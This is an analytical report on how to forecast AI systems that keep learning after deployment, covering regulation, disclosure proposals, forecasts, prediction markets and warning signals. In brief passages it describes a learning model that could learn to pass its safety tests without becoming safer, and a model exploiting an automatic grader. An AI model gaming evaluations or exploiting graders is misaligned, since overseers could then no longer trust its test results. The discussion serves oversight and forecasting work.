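Lawmakers have anticipated systems that keep learning, though mostly for narrower products than chatbots.

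| Route | What sets it off | Who sees the result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Sale or first use; later changes outside the provider's plan | Authorities and customers; for many uses, a public database | Originally due in August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A new model, a material change, or six months | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary code; the legal duties behind it began in August 2025 |
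| US medical-device change plans | An application to sell the device | The regulator, with a public summary | In force |
| US government access before release | A planned release | The government | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Fixed deadlines | Outside auditors | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The EU AI Act explicitly addresses high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. Their providers must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law, but changes the provider set out at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must describe those changes in its technical file and in its instructions to customers. For many high-risk uses, such as recruitment, the instructions also go into a public EU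 database, so anyone could eventually look up a declared plan to keep learning. A general chatbot or coding assistant is not high-risk merely because it learns, so Composer's loop would normally fall outside these rules.

The code of practice is more relevant to such products. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and must update it if a change undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, including one for models that have not changed. A company that relied on that exception would therefore be claiming that its model had not changed, but normally only the AI Office would learn of this.

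Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A round of the Composer-like loop in the earlier budget example takes 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a thousandth of the limit. The company would reach the limit after about 1,100 rounds, or less than eight months, if the rounds are added together, but would never reach it if each round is counted separately. This case is plausible, since Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

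The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes before they happen. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's December 2024 guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, including updates that differ between hospitals.

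The number of devices with such plans would be a poor measure of learning, because a plan may cover a single retrain that engineers run and release by hand. A forecaster also could not tell from it whether any device releases its own updates. Manufacturers document each change in their own quality records and do not normally report it to the FDA. A forecaster would need to search the public summaries for plans that allow automatic updates, and then check whether any manufacturer had used that permission.

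The federal arrangements for frontier models depend more heavily on a release date. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. If a model changed every five hours, a version that officials received 30 days before release would be 144 updates old by launch day. The government could treat the first launch as the only release and never examine what the model learned later, or it could ask to see the model again whenever it had changed by more than an agreed amount. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which approach it would take.

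Audits are a better fit because an auditor can examine how a company controlled its updates over a whole year. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under the White House accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. SpaceX owns Cursor, so SpaceX's auditor could find out whether the five-hour loop still runs and whether a person approves each checkpoint. This would help forecasters only if the standards cover live updates and the auditor publishes the findings.

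### Disclosures that would produce better signals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several rules for models that learn after deployment. The rules are meant to keep safety tests valid, but they would also give forecasters much of the information they lack.

Drift bounds would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it strayed too far. The Initiative leaves the measure open. A company could use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. If the tested model gives response *y* with probability P₀(*y*) and the current model gives it with probability Pₜ(*y*), the distance for one prompt is

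D = Σ P₀(*y*) × ln[P₀(*y*) / Pₜ(*y*)],

summed over all possible responses. Suppose the tested model refused a harmful request 99% of the time and the current one refuses it 90% of the time. Then D = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10), or about 0.07. A model that used to open half its replies with a greeting and now does so 68% of the time has moved the same distance. Yet the first model has become ten times as likely to help with something harmful. An overall average would treat these changes alike, so a useful bound needs separate limits for safety behaviour. Published month by month, the figures would also reveal whether a model was changing steadily or in occasional jumps.

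Update logs would be even more valuable. The Initiative wants detailed records of what a model learned in deployment. If each entry also recorded who or what selected the examples, set the training method and approved the result, the log would directly cover three of the four decisions in the grid. Testing a model's answers cannot recover that information. For a model updated as often as Composer, the log would have about 1,750 entries a year, few enough to publish in summary.

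The Initiative also suggests separating the stable parts of a model, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Outsiders would then know which weights could change. The separation offers less protection than it seems to, because an adapter can alter a model's behaviour without changing any of the original weights.

Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with ongoing monitoring, giving regulators a live view of the model's behaviour. The Initiative acknowledges that a model that learns from everything it encounters also learns from its tests. It might learn to pass them without becoming any safer, and keep its certification while its behaviour elsewhere changed. Checking the model's internal mechanisms might avoid this problem. For example, if researchers had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every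 batch of updates. The tools for tracking such features through training are not yet mature.

### Privacy terms, job advertisements and remarks

Without such rules, people often look for hints in other material, especially privacy terms. These are weak evidence of learning after deployment, because a company needs the same legal basis to train an ordinary new version on conversations. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked consumers whether it may use their chats for training, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years. If anything, the long retention period suggests ordinary development, since a system that learns while deployed can use its data within hours. A setting that let users erase what a model's weights had learned from them would be much stronger evidence.

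Job advertisements mostly show what a company hopes to build. A company may hire continual learning researchers years before it has a product, and it may never have one. An advertisement for engineers on call overnight to reverse live weight updates would be better evidence of deployment, since few companies would staff a night shift for research alone.

Executives' remarks are checked less than formal reports. What executives say about the present deserves more weight than what they predict, especially when it matches a detailed technical account, as Cassano's remarks about Composer did. Musk's promise about Grok had no such account to support it.

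## What have forecasters predicted, and how would their questions be resolved?

Published forecasts for continual learning range from the end of this month to the 2040s. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they also use "continual learning" to mean quite different things, from a system that keeps better notes to a model that retrains itself. Few say what evidence would prove them right.

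### A small survey of safety researchers

A 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, conducted for a series of essays on continual learning, received ten responses. One respondent asked for their answers to stay private, and four of the other nine were anonymous. The remaining five were Nikola Jurkovic of METR, Alex Mallen and Anders Cairns Woodruff of the safety research group Redwood Research, and two doctoral students at the University of Toronto. Every question was optional, and only six people answered one of the main forecasting questions.

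The survey defined an effective continual learner as an agent that keeps updating during deployment, learns new capabilities efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget old ones. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that such agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those gave less than 30%. Another question was about the first "transformative" AI, defined as AI that can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Four of six respondents gave more than a 50% chance that it would be a continual learner, and three of those gave more than 70%. The two results are compatible if respondents expect transformative AI to take longer than three years.

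Answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. If one person had changed their mind, "five of seven" could have become "four of seven", so the counts are very weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

The comments are more useful. One respondent who gave widespread agents a 40% chance would have given 65% to working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Two thought the definition required weight updates and so excluded a model that writes down skills for itself. Another thought the definition was too loose to forecast. One suggested that continual learning might be closer than it looks, because agents working inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and skill files.

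### Predictions with dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the most specific prediction. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-2 is "built to never really finish training". From January 2027, OpenBrain updates the weights every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. By March, two of its data centres are updating the weights while three more produce training data.

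OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 inside the company and chooses the tasks it trains on. The prediction could therefore come true without the public seeing it and without the model directing its own learning. Composer's weights were changing every five hours by March 2026, so daily updates are not especially fast, although Composer is a narrower product.

| Forecaster | Made in | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
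| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | "Every day, the weights get updated to the latest version" | January 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | June 2025 | AI learns on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | 50% by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | June 2025 | Patel's wording | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | October 2025 | "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues" | About 2035 |
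| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | December 2025 | Continual learning probably "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | February 2026 | Solved "primarily via skills and context" | Clear within the year |

Karpathy's ten-year estimate covers several weaknesses, including poor computer use, so it isn't a forecast for continual learning alone. Patel's wording requires human-level learning in any white-collar job. A model with fixed weights might meet that standard by using excellent notes, while a model that updated its weights every hour would not if it learned more slowly than a new employee. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used a similar standard. The Information reports that he expects it to take 5 to 20 years before AI can learn new knowledge as well as a person.

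Kokotajlo's date is earlier because he expects AI to automate coding first, then AI research, after which advances that seem likely in 2032 would arrive within the same year. On this view, automated research would produce models that learn on the job, so their absence today is no reason to expect automated research to be slow.

Patel drew a different conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were spending heavily on teaching models specific skills before release, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were soon going to direct their own learning on the job. The spending is some evidence that the companies did not expect this soon, but it is weaker evidence than Patel suggests because, as Cursor's engineers found, a model has to be good before people will use it enough for it to learn from them.

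### Which predictions have come due

At least one prediction about weight updates has clearly failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, quotes a commenter who expected a small model at about GPT-4's level that would be "constantly learning and updating weights" within six months. The review grades the prediction false.

Douglas's forecast ends in less than four weeks, but grading it requires a definition of "satisfying." A developer whose coding agent now remembers a project for months might accept that continual learning is solved, but someone waiting for a leading general-purpose model to update its own weights in public use would not. Products have mostly used skills and context, as Mowshowitz predicted, but that forecast is also hard to grade because whether the results are good enough depends on the user.

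Errors in past AI forecasts give some guidance on the dates. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Most forecasters, including AI experts, had predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress, and readers who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 would have done well. Allowing Douglas's one-year forecast to take up to three times as long, as in that example, gives a range from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. This adjustment is rough, because Douglas is a researcher rather than a company leader, and a general record of AI forecasts may not apply to one unsolved problem.

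*AI 2027* places the start of daily updates in January 2027, which is next month. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated 70–90%. The scenario came out 21 months before January 2027, so at 70–90% of its pace, the daily updates would start between about March and October 2027.

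The group's latest estimate implies an earlier date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's November assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI has already made progress at the company 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The scenario reaches that level of acceleration five months later. Shifting every event in the scenario five months earlier would put the start of daily weight updates in August 2026. Neither calculation is really a forecast of weight updates, because a company chooses how often to retrain and may have no reason to do it daily.

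The November update's headline forecasts are about automated research. Its authors all now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would probably meet Patel's standard for learning on the job, but the headline forecasts don't specify whether its weights would change. Patel has also become more optimistic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 2032 for ordinary on-the-job learning.

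### The market behind the 17%

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. As of 26 June 2026, it listed a 17% chance of a "major breakthrough in LLM [large language model] continual learning" by December 2026 and a 78% chance by December 2027.

The 2026 figure appears to come from Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*. People on Manifold bet play money, and the price of a question serves as its estimated probability. This question's price was 40% in late October 2025, when a dozen traders had bet very little. Both prices are too old to use as current estimates.

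The two figures from June also look odd together. If the chance of a breakthrough stayed at 17% for each six months, the total chance by the end of 2027 would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. For the total to reach 78%, the chance of a breakthrough during 2027, if none came before, would have to be (78 − 17)/83, or about 73%. Traders may have expected research to accelerate sharply. But with markets this small, the difference could also come from a few people betting on one question and not the other.

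The criteria require a breakthrough that makes language models better at learning from context, for example by learning from their mistakes during a task. It must also be a new concept and not just the result of more scaling, apply to general models, win wide acceptance, and appear in models the public can use. A paper like the one on Titans would not be enough. The criteria do not require any weights to change, so the 17% and the 78% are not estimates of how likely a shift away from fixed weights is.

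A much closer match is Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, which stood at 57% in May 2026. LMArena ranks models by users' votes. To resolve "yes", a model in its top ten must have a public version that changes its weights automatically during or after users' sessions, with each update building on earlier ones. Retrieved documents, long contexts and saved conversations don't count. Neither do weekly batches of training or adapters that start afresh each time.

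The creator added some of these conditions after noticing that Google already let customers train adapters for Gemini. Traders also asked whether the version that learns must be the one on LMArena, and the creator decided that it need not be. If a company built a loop like Composer's on another developer's top-ten open model, traders could still argue over whether the result was a "version" of that model. They could also argue over whether an update every five hours, using everyone's data, happens "after user sessions".

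### Do the weights need to change at all?

Several forecasters doubt that weight-based learning will be worth the effort. Mowshowitz doubts it because companies release a better model every few months. Customers would lose anything they had trained into the old weights unless they repeated the training or stayed one model behind.

Repeating the training may be cheap if the company keeps the training examples. In the earlier budget example, one pass over a month of a person's conversations cost a little over $2, so a year's worth would cost about $27. Learning from rewards is harder to carry over to a new model, because the users were reacting to what the old model did. Frequent new releases therefore weaken the case for training habits into the weights more than the case for training facts into them.

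Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, describes an example from work with Claude Opus 4.6. While planning a project, the model found that an unrelated project two months earlier had run into trouble with the same tool, and it planned around the problem. Ball sees this as on-the-job learning with existing methods, and for practical purposes it was. But the earlier problem was recorded in files the model could search, so the example is less informative about skills that aren't written down, such as a video editor's sense of which joke an audience will like.

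Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, argues that context can have the same effect as a weight update. The mathematics is simple for a stripped-down attention layer. Suppose the layer stores each earlier item *i* as a key *kᵢ*, which describes the item, and a value *vᵢ*, which is what to recall. Given a new query *q*, it adds up the values according to how well their keys match:

output = Σ *vᵢ*(*kᵢ* · *q*) = (Σ *vᵢkᵢ*ᵀ)*q*.

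The part in brackets is a matrix, and it acts on *q* just as a matrix of weights would. If an ordinary layer starts with all its weights at zero and is trained to return *vᵢ* when given *kᵢ*, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1, one training step produces exactly the same matrix. Reading the text therefore has the same effect as a training step, but the effect disappears when the text does. Attention in real models is more complicated, so the match is not exact.

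Hammond expects attempts at continual learning to compress what is in the context into a small weight update, which a company could test before the next session. He doubts that this will add much while companies keep releasing better base models.

Those who disagree say that in-context learning mostly recombines concepts the model already has, while training can form new ones. *Continual Learning - The Missing Piece of AGI*, an essay on how to define general intelligence, distinguishes between storing an experience and learning from it. A system with perfect records could look up every past mistake and still be no better at the underlying skill.

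A model can probably gain new abilities without weight changes, contrary to the strong version of this argument. A frozen model can write and save a program that does something the model could not do unaided, and use it from then on. Changing the weights also doesn't guarantee a new ability. The best edit in Fan and colleagues' experiment mainly helped the model finish answers it could already work out. It is more plausible that training is better for skills that are hard to write down or that depend on many faint clues. The comparison by Harrington and colleagues supports this for a small model, although it did not include looking things up.

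The two sides predict different results over long periods of related work. If context is enough, agents with good notes should keep improving over hundreds of tasks, and customers should readily abandon their tuned weights when a better model comes out. If new abilities require training, agents with notes should level off and be overtaken by systems that update their weights, and customers should pay to carry their training over to the new model. Continual Learning Bench has not yet run this comparison.

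Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggests a more gradual route. People learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and a model could do the same through reinforcement learning. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but Greenblatt thinks both gaps are matters of degree and are shrinking. Kongsilp's self-judging models, which improved for a week and then collapsed, suggest that poor self-judgment is still a serious problem, at least in small models. If Greenblatt is right, continual learning could arrive without a conceptual breakthrough, and the market behind the 17% could resolve "no" even if models learned very well.

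The essay on general intelligence argues that nobody can forecast continual learning, because there is no measurable progress to extrapolate. That was more accurate before this year's benchmarks, which measure gains from context and notes. There is still no comparable trend for weight updates in leading models. Forecasting is still possible without such a trend, but the ranges should be very wide, as the survey's were.

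### The same product, different answers

A third wording, "a significant advance in continual learning", appears in Manifold's question collection *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. Its creator says a model should remember facts and skills over a long period like a human, and avoid the glaring memory errors of the agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest. When another user suggested a benchmark that reports rewards, gains and costs, a trader asked how high the scores would have to be. The criteria include no number, so the creator will have to use judgement.

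Two hypothetical products show how much a question's resolution depends on its wording. Both are leading general-purpose assistants that remember a year of work as well as a good colleague would. Product A has frozen weights and a new kind of context memory that experts accept as a conceptual breakthrough. Product B trains an adapter after every session, building on the previous updates. Its engineers developed it by gradually refining known methods, and a fixed script chooses what it learns.

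| "Continual learning is solved" means | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| A major conceptual breakthrough in learning from context | Yes | No |
| Automatic, cumulative weight updates in a leading model | No | Yes |
| Remembering facts and skills like a human | Yes | Yes |
| A deployed model directs its own weight updates | No | No |

The first three rows follow the Manifold questions, and the last follows the working definition of self-directed learning. A forecaster could be right about all three markets without knowing whether models had begun to direct their own learning.

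### A question that could be resolved

The following draft is meant to close that gap: *Will a general-purpose AI model in commercial service direct its own weight updates for at least 90 days before 1 January 2029?*

| Element | Condition for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Product | The public or paying businesses can use it on normal terms, for work in many fields. It has at least 10,000 users. Internal tools and research previews do not count. |
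| Kind of update | Use of the product leads to changes in the weights that produce later answers. Adapters count. Updates build on earlier ones, and their effect remains after the user clears all context and notes. Training that a person starts by hand and ordinary new versions do not count. |
| The model's role | In at least half of the updates, the deployed model or a copy of it does one of three things: it seeks out or creates training material it lacked, designs the change to the weights, or decides whether to keep the change with the power to overrule a fixed test. Sorting or scoring existing conversations is not enough. |
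| Duration | At least 20 updates over 90 consecutive days, with no gap longer than 14 days. The company may reverse individual updates but may not return to the original weights. |
| Evidence | A technical account from the company, or a finding by an auditor, regulator or researcher with access to the training records. Executives' remarks, benchmark scores and the model's own account are not enough. |
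| Deadline | The 90 days end by 31 December 2028, and the evidence is public by 31 March 2029. Otherwise the answer is "no". |

Three judges with no bets on the question would settle disputes by majority vote. A system could still qualify if a person approves each release, because the working definition requires the model to make only one of the decisions.

None of the systems described so far would qualify. Composer would fail the requirement about the model's role, and Fan and colleagues' model would fail the one about the product. Agent-2 would also fail the product requirement, even if everything in *AI 2027* came true.

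The evidence rule is the draft's main weakness, because the question could resolve "no" after the event had happened if the company kept quiet. A forecaster who gives the event a 30% chance and expects half of such cases to become public in time should therefore forecast 15%.

The answers would be more informative if forecasters were also asked a second question that leaves out the row on the model's role. Every "yes" to the full question would also be a "yes" to the shorter one, so dividing the full question's forecast by the shorter one's gives the chance that a model directs its own updates if regular updating happens. For example, forecasts of 15% and 50% would give 30%. The 57% from Manifold can't serve as the second forecast, because the Manifold question's rules on rankings and timing differ from the draft's.

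## How early would the signals appear, and how far can they be trusted?

Even with a well-defined question, a forecaster has to decide how much each new paper, product or leak should change the estimate. That depends on how long before the event the signal appears and how often it appears without the event following.

The lead time is the interval between the two:

lead time = date of the event − date of the signal.

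It can be negative. If a company starts a self-directed learning loop in March and discloses it in September, the disclosure has a lead time of minus six months. A false alarm is a signal that no shift follows by a date the forecaster has set in advance. Without such a date, nobody could ever call a signal false, because the shift might still come. A missed event is a shift that arrives without the signal. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence:

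likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the shift is coming) / P(signal, if it is not).

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster gives the shift a 10% chance of arriving within two years. A signal then appears that is four times as likely if the shift is coming (60%) as if it is not (15%).

Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the shift is coming in 100, and the signal appears in 60 of those. It also appears in 135 of the other 900. The shift is therefore coming in 60 of the 195 situations with a signal, or 31%. More than two-thirds of the signals are false alarms because the shift was unlikely to begin with.

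The same calculation is quicker with odds, since the new odds are the old odds times the ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is 31% again. A second signal of the same strength gives 16 to 9, or 64%, provided it is independent of the first, meaning that its chances of appearing, 60% and 15%, are the same whether or not the first signal has appeared.

Signals about AI are rarely that independent. If the first signal was a paper, the second may be a news story about it. Once the paper is out, the story might follow 78% of the time if the shift is coming and 60% of the time if it is not. The story's ratio is therefore only 1.3, which should move the forecaster from 31% to 37%. Google's sleep framework drew public attention three times in about a year. Anyone who counted those as three independent signals, each with a ratio of 4, would go from 10% to 88%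 based on one line of research.

If the signal fails to appear, that is evidence against the shift. The likelihood ratio is then 40/85, which lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%. Both results would be weaker evidence if companies became more secretive and the signal appeared only 30% of the time even when the shift was coming. Seeing it would then raise the estimate to 18% instead of 31%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 8%.

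These percentages are invented to show the method. Measuring real ones would require a record of many comparable shifts, including the signals that came before each and similar signals that no shift followed. No such record exists for changes in how AI systems learn, but one recent shift has a clear date and is fairly well documented.

### The precedent of reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of its first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning trained the model to make better use of its own written reasoning, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. On a hard school mathematics exam, o1-preview solved 45% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The full o1 model,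 still unreleased at the time, solved 74%.

Some of the groundwork was public long before. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) described an OpenAI model that grades each step of a mathematical solution. People labelled 800,000 steps to train it. When the grader picked the best of many attempts at each problem, the system solved 78% of a sample from a difficult test set. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions, but they called doing so with reinforcement learning "a natural next step". Researchers suggest next steps in most papers and few of them become products, so this one looks like a strong hint only in hindsight.

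Press reports appeared in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The project, called Q\*, could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students. Hetzner's Fortune article, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (2023), relied on Reuters for the story, so a forecaster who counted both articles would have counted the same two sources twice.

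*Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (Reuters, July 2024) reported that Q\* was now called Strawberry. Two sources had seen demonstrations earlier that year, and OpenAI had been hinting to developers that a release was close. One source compared Strawberry with the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method from Stanford researchers in which a model improves by creating its own training data. Reuters could not establish how close the product was to release. The Information later reported that OpenAI's researchers hoped to launch it "as soon as this fall".

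| Public signal | Date | Lead time before o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paper on a model that grades whole solutions | Late 2021 | Almost 3 years |
| OpenAI paper on grading each step | May 2023 | 15 months |
| Press reports about Q\* | November 2023 | Nearly 10 months |
| Report about Strawberry | July 2024 | 2 months |
| Report of a planned launch | Summer 2024 | Weeks |

The lead time depends heavily on which signal a historian counts as the first. The 2021 paper belongs to the same line of work, but it was a poor reason to expect a new kind of model in 2022. The signals that came closest to indicating a date appeared only weeks in advance.

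### Who read the signals correctly

Within two days of the first press reports, Nathan Lambert published a detailed interpretation, *The Q\*, hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023), in his newsletter Interconnects. He argued that public papers already contained most of what outsiders needed to work out what Q\* was. His hypothesis was that OpenAI was having a model explore branching trees of reasoning, using another model instead of people to grade the steps, and training on the results by reinforcement learning. He also thought this was a much smaller leap than excited observers assumed.

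The general direction was right, since o1 did come from large-scale reinforcement learning on long reasoning, but the mechanism was probably wrong. When o1-preview came out, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* still proposed that o1 generated and rated several candidate steps at a time, and it treated an OpenAI representative's statement that o1 was a "model" and "not a system" with some suspicion. About three months later, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued instead that plain reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could explain o1, without any tree search or step-by-step rewards.

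Results from another company, DeepSeek, then supported the simpler explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company trained its reasoning model by giving a mathematics answer a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek had also tried step-by-step rewards and tree search, but dropped both. Steps were hard to define and harder to judge, the model would exploit an automatic grader, and the component meant to guide the search was difficult to train. DeepSeek's results show that the two techniques outsiders had watched most closely were not necessary, though they don't prove that OpenAI used the same method as DeepSeek.

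A forecaster could therefore see roughly where OpenAI was heading ten months ahead, but a specialist still couldn't be sure of the method after the product was on sale. This is a reason to watch for results that any successful mechanism for self-directed learning would produce, rather than for signs of one mechanism, such as sleep phases or direct edits to the weights.

Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* gave the more cautious reading in late 2023, and that reading has held up well. It cited OpenAI's papers and the hiring of Noam Brown, who had built a superhuman poker AI, as grounds for guessing that OpenAI was combining language models with search and reinforcement learning. It described Q\* as a possible step towards general reasoning but not a threat to humanity, and noted that Reuters had not seen the letter to the board.

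Another of its expectations concerns learning after deployment. The article noted that a person at a whiteboard learns from each failed attempt, while a trained network's weights stay fixed, and suggested that a truly general reasoner would need some way to learn new abstractions as it worked. Models have since become far better at reasoning even though their weights are still fixed. Researchers got around an obstacle that had seemed to require a deeper change, and they may do so again with learning on the job.

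### Signals of shifts that did not come

The clearest false alarm about this shift was a chatbot with 175 billion weights and a long-term memory, which Meta put on a public web page in August 2022. The full title of *BlenderBot 3* (2022) calls it "a deployed conversational agent that continually learns to responsibly engage". A forecaster looking for models that learn from their users would have seen a large public system, a stated aim of continual learning and a stream of feedback from users.

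An ordinary retrain followed. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes how Xu, Ju and colleagues collected 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, paid people to assess the quality of the data, and trained a new version called BlenderBot 3x. About 30% of participants had been abusive or had tried to provoke bad answers, so the researchers needed methods to avoid learning from them. The new version gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. Learning from users improved the system, but people ran the process and released the result as a new model, so the 2022 announcement was a false alarm for anyone who had expected self-directed learning within three years.

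The Q\* reports mixed a true signal with a false one. The project was real and led to an important product, a better reasoner. The suggestion that it might endanger humanity drew far more attention, but a system at grade-school level was weak evidence for it. Anyone who believed that suggestion would have expected far more than the project delivered, though dismissing the whole story because of it would have meant missing the shift.

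Reasoning models are only one case, which is very little evidence. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how often press reports of a secret breakthrough lead to a major product within a year, and starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one success in one try, the rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 99%. Even that range is too optimistic, because it assumes the case was picked at random. People remember Q\* because o1 followed. Code names that led nowhere are harder to find, and nobody has counted them.

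The comparison is also imperfect. OpenAI wanted customers to know that o1 was different, so it announced the shift on a known date. A company that let its model choose what to learn might tell customers only that the product had improved.

### The likely order for self-directed learning

The signals would most naturally appear first in papers, then in use inside a laboratory, then in limited products, then in general products, and finally in full disclosure of who makes which decisions. Researchers can try an idea on a small open model long before a company can afford it at scale, as Zweiger and colleagues did with SEAL. A laboratory would probably test a promising method next on its own agents. The first products would be for coding and similar tasks with clear feedback. A general assistant would come later because much of its work has no clear right answer. Detailed disclosure would tend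 to come last because a company gains little by publishing who chose the training examples and might help its rivals.

There could be long gaps between these stages. AISI notes that people often adopt a technology well after it is developed. Reasoning models, however, were released publicly well under a year after the first demonstrations that outsiders are known to have seen.

Some milestones are better warning signs than others. *Artificial Canaries* proposes a way to find early signs of major AI progress by combining expert judgement with causal graphs, which map how one milestone leads to another. In a rough graph for self-directed learning, almost every route would include a dependable way to tell good lessons from bad ones. Kongsilp's self-judging models collapsed because they lacked one, and engineers at Cursor had to repair the reward by hand. A general solution to forgetting looks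 less essential, because a company could confine the learning to a disposable adapter. Progress in judging lessons should therefore change a forecast more than equally impressive progress in preventing forgetting.

If a company keeps its research secret, its product could come out before any paper describes the method. OpenAI released o1-preview four months before DeepSeek published an account of how to train a reasoning model. If a laboratory developed self-directed learning privately and nobody leaked it, the public could have no warning before it was deployed.

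A laboratory's use of self-directed learning on its own agents would give perhaps several months' warning of a public product. But forecasters who worry about what happens inside laboratories are trying to predict that internal use itself, and almost every public signal would come too late for them, as in the scenario of *AI 2027*.

A gradual change might include no single event that could be dated. Cursor, for example, could replace a fixed rule for selecting training data with a separate judge model, then let the live model advise the judge, and finally let the live model choose the data itself. If the live model's share of these decisions rose steadily from zero to 100% over two years, it would pass 10% almost ten months before it passed 50%. Two observers using those thresholds could therefore disagree by almost ten months about the same signal's lead time.

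Faster research should shorten the gaps. If research moved twice as fast as before, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, the 15 months between the step-grading paper and o1-preview would shrink to seven or eight. This is a rough guide, because AI may not speed up safety reviews, customer trials or data centre construction by the same amount.

### Comparing the signals

In the table, E marks an entry based on evidence from at least one documented case or test, and J marks a judgement. The lead times are for a general commercial product that directs its own learning. Nearly all of them are judgements, because no such product has yet appeared to measure them against.

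| Signal | Expected lead time | Main false alarm | Main way of missing the shift | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 6 months to 3 years (J) | The method stays in the laboratory (J) | The company does not publish (E) | Moderate: researchers choose what to report (J) |
| Benchmark gains | 3 to 18 months (J) | Better notes or longer context (E) | Nobody tests the newest systems (E) | Moderate: developers can train for the test (J) |
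| Press leaks | Weeks to 10 months (E, from reasoning models) | A real project with exaggerated importance (E) | Nobody leaks (J) | Easy: a company can drop hints (J) |
| Product practices | Up to 12 months (J) | Fast retraining under fixed rules (E) | The company does not describe its loop (J) | Easy: "learns from you" can mean saved notes (J) |
| Outside tests of a product | None, or negative (J) | New instructions or routing (E) | Small adapters or steady change (E) | Moderate: a company can filter out planted facts (J) |
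| Computing budgets | None, or negative (J) | More training before release (J) | The cost disappears in the total (J) | Moderate: companies choose their categories (J) |
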